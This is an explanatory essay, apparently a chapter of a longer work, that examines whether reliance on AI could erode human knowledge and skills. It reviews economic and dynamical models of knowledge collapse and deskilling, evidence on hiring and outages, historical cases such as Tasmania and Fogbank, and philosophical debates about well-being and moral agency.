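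Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault to repair her own system. If she posts an explanation online, this by-product of her work can help thousands of other engineers. She gets almost nothing for that contribution, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. Across a whole community, these by-products sustain general knowledge.

1 / (next generation's X) = 1 / (X + m × everyone's effort) + D

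The number m converts effort into shared knowledge. D stands for drift, since knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, for example when a new disease appears.

Suppose X is 4, D is 0.05 and one generation's effort adds 1 to X. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the next generation's X is 1/0.25, which is still 4. If AI advice leads people to halve their effort, it adds only 0.5. X then falls to about 3.7 in the next generation and, if effort stays at that level, eventually settles at about 2.9.

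But effort would not stay at that level. People gain less from studying their own case when general knowledge is poorer, so they cut back again as X falls. How far the decline goes depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people change their effort when its reward changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level without disappearing, unless AI advice becomes almost perfectly accurate. If it is above 4, a society that starts with general knowledge above a tipping point keeps a large stock of it in the long run, while one that starts below that point ends up with none, an outcome Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

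More accurate AI raises the tipping point, so a society needs more general knowledge to avoid losing it. Above a certain accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero however much the society had at the start.

The same reasoning explains how better AI can make people worse off. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the burden of effort.

| | General knowledge good enough | Context-specific knowledge good enough | Both good enough |
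|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Fairly accurate AI | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Very accurate AI | 50% | 98% | 49% |

Fairly accurate AI is worth having because the benefit of better advice outweighs the loss of general knowledge. As accuracy rises further, advice has little room left to improve, while each additional loss of general knowledge undermines more good advice. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that there is a best level of accuracy, beyond which long-run welfare falls.

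Sharing knowledge more widely helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. In very large communities, the AI accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool what they learn. Going from one million people to ten million raises that limit about as much as going from ten million to a hundred million.

### Doubts about the model

An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response, in which a 10 per cent fall in the reward for studying leads people to cut their studying by roughly a third or more. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and don't estimate the elasticity for any real occupation, though they expect it to be lower in professions that require years of training. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary for general readers, says AI would erode shared knowledge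 in those professions without eliminating it. The cut-off also depends on how effort turns into shared knowledge. In one extension, where halving effort cuts contributions to a quarter, the cut-off falls to 2.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Good posts declined as well as poor ones. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, treats this as partial evidence and stresses that the model does not make catastrophe certain. Many programmers presumably got their answers from a chatbot instead, so fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge, but a solution worked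 out in a private chat does not help the next person with the same problem.

A more basic objection is that the model leaves out older experts. Each generation in it consists of identical people who make one decision and then disappear. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins points out that real generations overlap, and that older experts often spend their time maintaining and passing on knowledge for its own sake. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that grandmothers shaped human evolution by providing food for the young after their own childbearing years. A retired surgeon who teaches for its own sake still has a reason to do so when good AI advice takes away a beginner's reason to study.

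Robbins is right about the mathematics. With a steady contribution from older experts, general knowledge could no longer fall to zero. It could still fall a long way, because a fixed contribution each generation sets a minimum but doesn't stop knowledge from declining toward it. Those experts also had to learn their subject when they were young. Today's beginners will be the older experts of 2070, so if they stop learning, the contribution Robbins relies on will shrink about forty years later.

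The economist Thiemo Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the model is too optimistic. He argues that financial markets already pay well for private predictions about individual people and poorly for checking and maintaining shared knowledge, so AI would be speeding up an existing trend. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

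### When AI holds the general knowledge

In the main version of the model, AI has complete information about the patient but adds nothing to general medical knowledge. Real systems answer general questions too. The model's result also depends heavily on the assumption that personal advice is worthless without human understanding, but a patient can benefit from the right prescription without understanding her disease.

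Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two steps. First, they let AI pool what people know, so that the community sharing each discovery grows exponentially as AI gets more accurate. General knowledge still falls towards zero if the growth rate is less than half the elasticity of effort. Then they let AI make its own discoveries, which adds a new term, S, to the equation for general knowledge.

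1 / (next generation's X) = 1 / (X + m × everyone's effort + S) + D

In the earlier example, if AI contributed 0.5 each generation, X would settle at 2.9 even if people made no effort. If AI contributed 1, X would stay at 4. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their results carry over only if AI cannot fully replace human discovery.

In mathematics, that condition is now in doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues named formal proof checking and the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as fields where AI can create real knowledge, because a computer can verify the result. In 2022, the AI system AlphaTensor found ways to multiply some matrices with fewer multiplications than any method people had devised. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

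Most knowledge has no such checker. For example, no program can confirm that a way of managing a hospital is sound. In those fields, AI systems may pick up one another's mistakes. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes how models retrained on earlier models' output can lose accuracy and variety, and notes that AI-written text is already common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers. Using AI is still the sensible choice for each person, even if everyone's combined use makes AI worse.

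Anthropologists know a similar problem as Rogers' paradox. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads. But the more people copy, the fewer check whether the copied knowledge still fits a changing world, and eventually the population may be no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses earlier research in which the paradox also appeared when people copied from AI. The paradox disappeared when people learned for themselves each time a copied answer failed, which they can do only if they still know how to learn the subject.

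Relying on one system for everything may be worse than relying on several. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a follow-up model in which AI systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn. Replacing them with a single global system makes people's beliefs in the model less accurate on at least one subject.

Even if AI solved all these problems, Russell's concern would remain. The model covers whether people have good enough knowledge to draw on when they make decisions, whereas Russell is concerned with whether anyone holds that knowledge in their own head. An AI system that discovered, stored and applied everything could keep hospitals running well while no human understood medicine. Knowledge would then be safe by the model's standard, but Russell's third premise would be true. Mathematicians at least kept up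 with AlphaTensor, as Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved on one of its results within days of their appearance in October 2022.

### Learning beside an expert

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words, such as an experienced banker's sense that something is wrong with a set of accounts. Beginners pick it up by working next to someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of software engineers at a large American company. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

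Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, built a model of this arrangement and revised it in June 2026. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and come away with that expert's skill. Because each working expert needs several novices, the best experts' skills spread, the weakest experts find it unprofitable to hire anyone, and the average improves. In the long run,

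Growth factor per generation = (novices per expert)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is higher when exceptional experts are less rare.

If machines take over some of the routine tasks, output rises at once because the machines do them better. But each top expert then needs fewer novices, and the rest go to work for weaker experts who could not previously afford to hire. Every novice still has a job, but more of them learn from mediocre teachers. With the values Ide uses in his illustrations, 1.7 novices per expert and a θ of 0.5, output grows by about 30 per cent a generation. If automation reduced that ratio to 1.5 novices per expert, output would grow by about 22 per cent.

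In the model, a novice cannot pay for a better teacher, even though the training would raise her earnings for life. She has no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill it can neither inspect nor repossess. She can offer only her labour, which the machine has made less valuable. Juniors at law firms and investment banks now trade labour for training in roughly this way, accepting exhausting hours for the chance to learn from the best people. Fetzer blames a related problem for what he considers a loss of know-how in Britain's skilled trades, where trained workers could easily leave and employers had less reason to train anyone.

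Automation could also have the opposite effect. If AI lets a senior banker supervise twice as many deals, she may take on more novices even though each deal needs fewer, which would spread her skills faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits this case less well.

His model gives Russell less support than its subject suggests. In the main version, automation slows the growth of expertise but does not cause it to decline, because novices inherit their teacher's skill perfectly. For a society to lose knowledge, something would have to disrupt the passing of skill from teacher to novice.

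### Fewer beginners

Employers have been hiring fewer beginners in jobs that AI can partly do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier.

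Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no comparable decline, and total employment across all the firms rose. Companies mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by the kind of knowledge they need. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that relied on knowledge that schools and textbooks can teach, and employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that relied on tacit skill. If AI is the cause, firms are valuing experience more while giving fewer people the chance to gain it.

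They do not claim that AI is the cause. Young workers in exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT, after a boom early in the pandemic. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and allowing for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. For 2022 to 2024, the payroll records show a gap of 13 points, but official survey data show a gap of only about 2, which could be due to chance.

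In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano compares such findings with evidence that AI assistants help the least experienced workers most. Both could be true if fewer people are hired but those who are hired learn faster. He also cites research by Lichtinger and Hosseini, who found that firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors but promoted more of those they already had.

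A shortfall of a fifth would not stop any occupation from passing on its knowledge, and most could probably do so while training far fewer people. A count of jobs also cannot test Ide's model, because in that model the damage depends on who teaches the beginners. Ide notes anecdotal reports that some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, which is the kind of shift he predicts, but nobody has yet tracked this shift systematically.

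### Tasmania and Fogbank

Whole societies may have lost skills before. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, the few thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians used a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors once made bone tools and ate fish, but evidence of both largely disappears by about 3,000 years ago.

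The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmania's population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most fall short, but a few surpass that person through luck or insight, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does.

Change in average skill = b × (0.58 + ln N) − a

N is the number of people learning from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number a measures how far copies tend to fall short, and b measures how much they vary. If a is seven times b, the skill decays in any group of fewer than about 620 learners. This can happen even if no one is lazy, and no single generation would notice much of a change.

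Other researchers doubt this account. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, and that among hunter-gatherers tool complexity depends more on the environment than on population. Giving up fish may have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more food for the same effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that population size does not explain past changes in technology. Henrich and others defended the theory, so Tasmania is at best a disputed example of lost knowledge.

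If Henrich is right, a connected world of eight billion people is much safer than an island of a few thousand. But N in his model is the number of people who learn a particular skill. If AI ran the world's power grids and only 500 people still practised running them by hand, a large general population would not protect that skill.

A better-documented modern case is that of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, which the United States made in the 1980s for some of its nuclear warheads. When the government needed more around 2000, it could no longer make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Engineers eventually succeeded in making it again, but the problem delayed the refurbished warhead by about a year.

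How much of this was forgetting is debatable. According to an account from Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, the original material had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which the new plant removed by cleaning its ingredients more thoroughly. The first workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew would not have solved the problem. They had kept the process working by repeating it, and the trouble began after production had stopped for more than a decade.

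## Whether dependence can be reversed

American engineers relearned how to make Fogbank, so lost knowledge can be recovered. Russell's fourth premise is that dependence on AI would be gradual and hard to reverse. Reversal could be hard because people were unable to regain their skills, or because they never had a good enough reason to try. Several mathematical models from 2026 mostly explain why people might not try, while research on relearning examines whether they would succeed.

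### A model of skill and delegation

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who does many similar tasks and delegates some to AI. Her skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means flawless work, and p is the share of tasks she delegates.

Change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d × p × s]

Inside the square brackets, (1 − p)(1 − s) is what she learns by practising. It is large when she does most tasks herself and still has a lot to learn. The term d × p × s, where d is the strength of decay, is what she forgets through disuse. The factor s(1 − s) keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

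Suppose d is 2 and she always delegates half her tasks. Her skill settles where learning and forgetting are equal, so 0.5 × (1 − s) = 2 × 0.5 × s, which gives s = 1/3. She reaches this level whether she started as a near-beginner or an expert. If she later stops delegating, her skill climbs back towards 1.

But people's habits respond to results. If a is the AI's skill, then

Change in p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

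The squared terms measure how far her work and the AI's work fall short of perfect, and k is how quickly she adjusts. She delegates more when the AI's work is better than hers and less when it is worse.

There are now two stable outcomes. Someone who falls behind the AI delegates more, so she practises less and falls further behind, until she delegates everything and has no skill left. Someone who stays ahead delegates less, so she practises more and improves, until she does everything herself. She can also stay balanced between these outcomes if she is exactly as good as the AI and practises just enough to offset what she forgets, but almost any small disturbance sends her towards one or the other.

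At the balance point, s = a and p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + d × a). With d still at 2, this gives:

| AI's skill | Her skill at the balance point | Share of tasks delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 / 1.8 = 0.11 |

A worker with a skill of 0.8 delegates a fifth of her tasks to an AI. If the AI's skill is 0.5, she loses a little skill at first, but she notices that the AI does worse than she does, delegates less and ends up fully skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.8, she ends up with no skill, because she could delegate only 11 per cent of her tasks without falling behind the AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI makes the low-skill outcome easier to fall into at every level of starting skill.

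Someone who starts out worse than the AI at a task does better work as soon as she delegates it. Her results may look good for a long time before they fall behind what she would have achieved by practising without the AI.

### People who never look ahead

The most important assumption is that the worker compares only today's results and never considers what delegating now will do to her skill next year. To test how much this matters, Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty to each delegated task, which can represent the value she places on staying in practice. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 makes her treat it as if its skill were 0.5, because 0.2² + 0.21 = 0.5². She could then delegate her fifth of the tasks and still end up fully skilled.

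Real people also don't delegate everything that AI could do for them. In an experiment described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners could get a complete solution from an AI assistant just by asking. Fewer than 40 per cent of those who had the assistant and no other support ever did.

Huang and Vishnoi also assume that practice eventually brings people to a perfect skill of 1, so a fully skilled person beats any AI with a lower skill. Russell, however, worries about machines that are better than everyone. If the AI's skill is also 1, everyone who delegates at all drifts towards no skill, but nobody's results get worse in the long run. In that case, the model supports Russell's prediction that people would become dependent, but gives no reason to think their work would suffer.

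Two stable outcomes also appear in versions of the model where people learn something from the AI's work, misjudge its quality or have several skills. However, Huang and Vishnoi have used only invented data to show how the model can be fitted, and they offer it as a description of general patterns.

In the model, anyone with a trace of skill left would eventually regain all of it if the AI disappeared. People stay dependent because the AI is still there and still outperforms them.

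### The "enrichment paradox"

Park, Kim and Han (2026) make a stronger claim in *The enrichment paradox*. They report that human skill collapses in their model once AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. The model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's but adds social pressure to delegate. The paper's title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predator and prey, much as better AI destabilises human skill in the model.

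The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people that added random variation in skill and delegation. It does not follow from the paper's equations, in which a fully skilled population that delegates nothing remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. In the simulations, average skill ended at 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. But the simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI slightly better than that outperformed most of them from the beginning. The threshold would probably have been higher if they had started with more skill.

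Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget by taking one reported decline from each of four fields. For example, the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell by 21 per cent in about 12 weeks, which gives

Forgetting rate = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12 = 0.02 per week

The model would have fitted a fall of 5 per cent or 50 per cent just as perfectly, with a different rate, so the fit is no evidence that the model is right. Park and colleagues concede that estimates of this kind have "zero degrees of freedom". Some of the declines are also doubtful measures of forgetting. The Turkish pupils scored lower in exams because they had learned less, not because they had lost skills. For airline pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once have passed.

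Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, their model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores. But it measures technology by internet use, not AI use. Teenagers do much more online than get help with mathematics, and scores may have fallen for other reasons, including curriculum changes and the pandemic. The average also fell gradually, from 500 to 472, so the data can't show whether skill would suddenly collapse at some threshold or recover afterwards. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence so far supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

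The claim about centuries conflicts with their own equations. In their model, people learn faster when they already have some skill, so starting again from nothing is slow. Without AI, and with their standard values,

Change in s = 0.05 × (s + 0.01) × (1 − s)

The paper states that people would need about 2,000 units of time to go from no skill to half of full skill, but elsewhere it gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. Solving the equation gives about 92. The figure of 2,000 seems to assume that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but learning speeds up as skill returns. At the paper's standard forgetting rate, people who delegate everything lose nine-tenths of their skill in about 77 units. Recovery would therefore take roughly as long as the decline, which is serious, but a decade of decline would not take centuries to reverse.

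### Why people may not go back

Competition is one obstacle to reversing dependence. A law firm that gives up AI will be slower while its staff relearn their skills, and its clients can go elsewhere. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a population in which people tend to copy whoever gets better results. Suppose a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1. In the simplest version of the model, people switch to AI in large numbers once its benefit reaches about 0.925, but they don't switch back until it has fallen to about 0.325. At a benefit of 0.6, the population could therefore be either skilled or dependent, according to its history.

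The trap is weaker if AI-assisted work loses more value when everyone's output looks alike, because original work is then worth more. It is also weaker if people stick with one way of working long enough for some to stay highly skilled.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a related model to show that how quickly people relearn matters more for reversing dependence than how quickly they forget. In the model, someone who gives up AI does poor work at first, and others copy her only if she improves enough before going back to it. When relearning is slow, a dependent population returns to unaided work only if the benefit of AI drops below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to 0.49. Faster forgetting doesn't change the threshold, but it does make it easier for people to become dependent in the first place.

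People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which is mildly encouraging. Lambiotte's model leaves out this advantage. In the model, a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same current skill improve at the same rate.

A temporary drop in the price of AI could also leave people dependent. Lambiotte raised the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI after 15 units of time at the higher level, but none did after 17. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, the tipping point would come after roughly four months. That is not a forecast, because neither Lambiotte nor Frigerio and colleagues fitted their models to data, and the people in both models are as short-sighted as Huang and Vishnoi's worker.

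Organisations may also have dismantled the systems and skills people would go back to. In 2010, the US Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters for navigation, because satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. In 2018, Congress passed a law calling for a new land-based backup for the satellites' timing signals. A company that has closed its training programme and let its senior staff go would face the same problem if it tried to stop using AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation permanently disempowers people only when they have no realistic way to restore their influence. A society that keeps its alternatives in working order can therefore delegate a great deal and still reverse course.

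People may not notice their loss of skill in time to act. Liu and colleagues class the gradual loss of skill and motivation as an AI risk that builds up over time. If a hospital's doctors lost 2 per cent of their unaided skill each year, they would lose about 18 per cent in a decade, but less than 0.2 per cent in any month. A doctor whose results with AI keep improving may not notice the decline.

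The usual surveys wouldn't reveal the loss either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that comparing heavy and light users of AI at one moment does not establish that anyone's skill has declined. Regularly testing the same people without AI could establish whether it has.

*Brainrot* (2026) treats deskilling as a spectrum, not a fixed end point at which a skill is completely gone. Because the decline is gradual, there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm, but for most of it people keep some skill to build on.

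### When the systems stop

The more people depend on a system, the more harm switching it off would do. If the fictional Southside hospital switched off its AI, it would miss 300 extra cancers while its radiologists got back into practice. Managers who knew this would have a good reason to keep the AI running, perhaps even if they had begun to distrust it.

In November 2026, several large organisations learned how disruptive a few hours without their systems could be. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that Microsoft's email, workplace tools and AI assistant, Copilot, failed around the world on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed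 payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages on 17 November.

Nobody has shown that AI caused any of these outages. Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix and said it did not stem from AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to urgent security repairs after an alert about flaws, which AI had helped to find, in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide.

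These outages are therefore evidence about dependence on computer networks in general. They suggest that having skilled people is sometimes not enough. Air traffic controllers and pilots still knew how to do their jobs on 13 November, but they needed the network to handle normal traffic, so the safe response was to keep aircraft on the ground. But engineers restored the main services within hours or days, so there were still people who could repair them, with or without help from AI.

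Outages of AI services have so far done less visible harm. When Claude went down in February 2026, and when the call-centre workers' assistant failed, people still had their skills or could put the work off. An outage would be much worse if AI agents were running a hospital's pharmacy or a city's water supply and no one could take over.

Frequent AI failures can help people stay in practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations with an AI capability of 0.9, average skill ended at 0.13 if the AI never failed and at 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Customers are unlikely to accept a service that fails that often, and as AI gets more reliable, people will get less of this accidental practice.

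### Manuals, experts and time

No society has depended on AI for a generation and then tried to give it up, so the evidence on recovery comes from smaller cases. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial and research on relearning offer fairly good evidence that individuals who once had a skill can recover it. People who never learned it would need someone to teach them.

Institutions can recover a lost skill too, if people somewhere still practice it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s. It brought the training back in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. By then a generation of officers had missed the training, but the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and the government still published the yearly tables that navigators use.

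People can sometimes recover a lost skill from written records without living experts, but this may be very slow. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years. Jean-François Champollion worked out how in 1822, more than twenty years after French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in Egyptian and Greek. He also knew Coptic, a late form of Egyptian that had survived in the church. Modern power stations are far better documented, but their records, like Fogbank's, may omit something the writers did not know was important.

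Reversing dependence also depends on who the remaining experts are. Lambiotte compared simulated populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill, and some returned to unaided work while others became completely dependent. In one typical case, skill held by people still working without AI did about three times as much to bring about a return as the same amount held by AI users. AI users' skill kept fading while they delayed going back. On this account, a hundred radiologists who still read scans themselves would do more to reverse dependence than a few hundred who used to.

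Recovery must also be fast enough. Suppose a city's water engineers need three weeks to relearn how to run the treatment works by hand, and the city has two days of clean water in storage. Their loss of skill is reversible, but the city would run out of clean water well before they recovered it.

A planned return to human operation would be much easier than an unplanned one. The engineers could practise one shift a week while the AI corrected their mistakes and taught them anything they had forgotten, and the city would not run short of water. If the AI failed suddenly, they would have to relearn the job without its help while the city depended on them for water.

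## Whether comfortable dependence would be a catastrophe

Russell's fifth premise is that dependence on AI would be a catastrophe even if every machine were reliable and obedient, nobody misused them, and people were content. In such a world, the engineers at a city's waterworks would never need the skills they had forgotten, because the AI running it would never fail.

Dependence could be bad because it is dangerous, or it could be bad in itself. Someone who objects only to the danger would accept dependence in this imagined world but still worry about it in the real one, where systems can fail faster than people can relearn the work those systems did. Studies of outages and relearning help measure the danger, but they can't settle whether dependence is bad in itself, because that depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have argued about since Plato.

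### What makes a life go well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. By that measure, a contented passenger on Russell's cruise ship may be better off than almost anyone alive today, which would make the fifth premise false.

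Critics of Bentham's hedonism ask us to imagine a soul choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If Bentham was right, the oyster's life is the better choice once it is long enough, yet many people would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill tried to save hedonism by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind, and that people who have known both kinds can tell which. Mill's version gives a reason to object to a ship where nobody reads or thinks, but not to one where passengers spend their days on Shakespeare. It also depends on judges who have known both kinds of pleasure, and after a few generations of ease there may be nobody left who has known the pleasure of mastering something hard.

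On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Russell relied on this idea when he told 80,000 Hours that human beings "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled". But contented passengers have what they want, which is a problem for his argument. Defenders of desire theories have had to address similar cases.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. Satisfying the craving every day doesn't seem to improve her life. One way to explain this is to give priority to desires about life as a whole, since she would presumably prefer not to be an addict. The first generation to hand everything to machines may be in her position if they would rather stay capable but accept each convenience as it comes.

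Their grandchildren are more like another of the encyclopedia's examples, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what either life is like, so he stays. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off leaving. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Even on this view, life on the cruise ship may not be bad for the passengers, because a fully informed passenger might still choose to stay in her chair. And if she doesn't actually want to be capable, making her capable would satisfy none of her desires, even if she would have wanted it with better information.

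On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The lists often include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy (running one's own life by one's own judgment). The passengers may have plenty of friendship but lack much of the other three, so these theories give the fifth premise its clearest support. They can also seem elitist, because they imply that a happy woman is missing something good for her that she neither wants nor would enjoy. Some philosophers compromise by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. On that view, a passenger who would hate chemistry loses nothing by not knowing any.

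### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing it was an illusion. In his 1989 version, people plug in for life, and friendly aliens offer the machine to everyone so that nobody has to stay behind to help others. Nozick thought we should refuse, and called plugging in "a kind of suicide" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2025). He argued that we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we were, and that the machine would cut us off from any reality deeper than a man-made one.

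Most people in studies agree with Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent refused to plug in in a study by Dan Weijers, as did 71 per cent in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. If so many people turn down a more pleasant life, the argument goes, the best explanation is that something besides pleasure is good for them.

The refusals have other explanations. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had disregarded the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others thought of their duties to their families. Some may have preferred to leave things as they were. To test this possibility, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Of those he told that their real life was in a prison, only 13 per cent chose reality.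 Those he told nothing about their real life divided roughly evenly. Weijers also asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life plugged in, and 55 per cent chose the machine for her.

Some philosophers now use a cleaner comparison of two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in an experience machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland found that more than 90 per cent of people preferred the real life when choosing for a stranger. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Anyone with even a slight doubt about hedonism also had a reason to pick the real life, since the stranger would lose no pleasure.

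Nozick's thought experiment supports Russell less than it seems to, because Russell's passengers are not deceived. Their friends are real, and they know that machines do the work. Someone who refuses to plug in because she wants contact with reality could board the ship without losing that contact. Only Nozick's other reasons, that we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, count against boarding.

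Hindriks and Douven's results suggest that illusion accounts for much of the resistance to the experience machine. When they replaced the machine with a pill that gave people pleasure without changing how they perceived the world, the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Pills are also more familiar, which may explain some of the difference. None of these experiments offered people a real but effortless life like the one Russell describes, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

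### From moral agents to moral patients

A person's life could be pleasant and still lack something that matters morally. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, distinguishes moral agents from moral patients. Agents understand moral rules and take responsibility for what they do. Patients are those whom others can harm or benefit, but who don't set moral goals for themselves. An adult is normally both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Danaher argues that automation will make adults live more like patients, although they will keep the capacity to be agents. He compares that capacity to a muscle that weakens without exercise.

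Danaher expects this to happen in three parts of life. Machines will take over most paid work, through which people now provide for others and develop virtues such as perseverance. A basic income would replace their wages but, in his view, would also make them recipients rather than providers. In government, officials will approve recommendations they can't understand or challenge. An official who stops a family's benefits because an algorithm suspects fraud has barely made a decision. People might then turn to their private lives, but digital assistants will choose their partners and coax them into exercising. Losing one of these outlets would do little harm, because people could put their energy into the others, but he worries that they will lose all three.

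His argument depends on agency mattering a great deal, and he gives three reasons to think it does: ancient Greek ethics identified a good life with active virtues such as courage, liberal states limit their own power because citizens can choose for themselves, and much moral progress has come from recognising slaves and women as agents. These examples show how much of Western morality relies on agency, but they do not quite show that people would be worse off in a civilisation that relied on it less. The point about liberal states is the most worrying, because a government has less reason to respect its citizens' choices if they hardly make any. But that is a harm dependence could lead to, more than something wrong with dependence itself.

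Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher has shown only that people will be tempted to rely on AI too much, not that most will give in. He cites the many readers who would refuse Nozick's experience machine. This is weak evidence because people may fail to act on their intentions, as Chan partly concedes. Someone who would never plug in for life might still accept one useful assistant after another. Chan also disputes only whether people will become passive, and doesn't address how bad it would be if they did.

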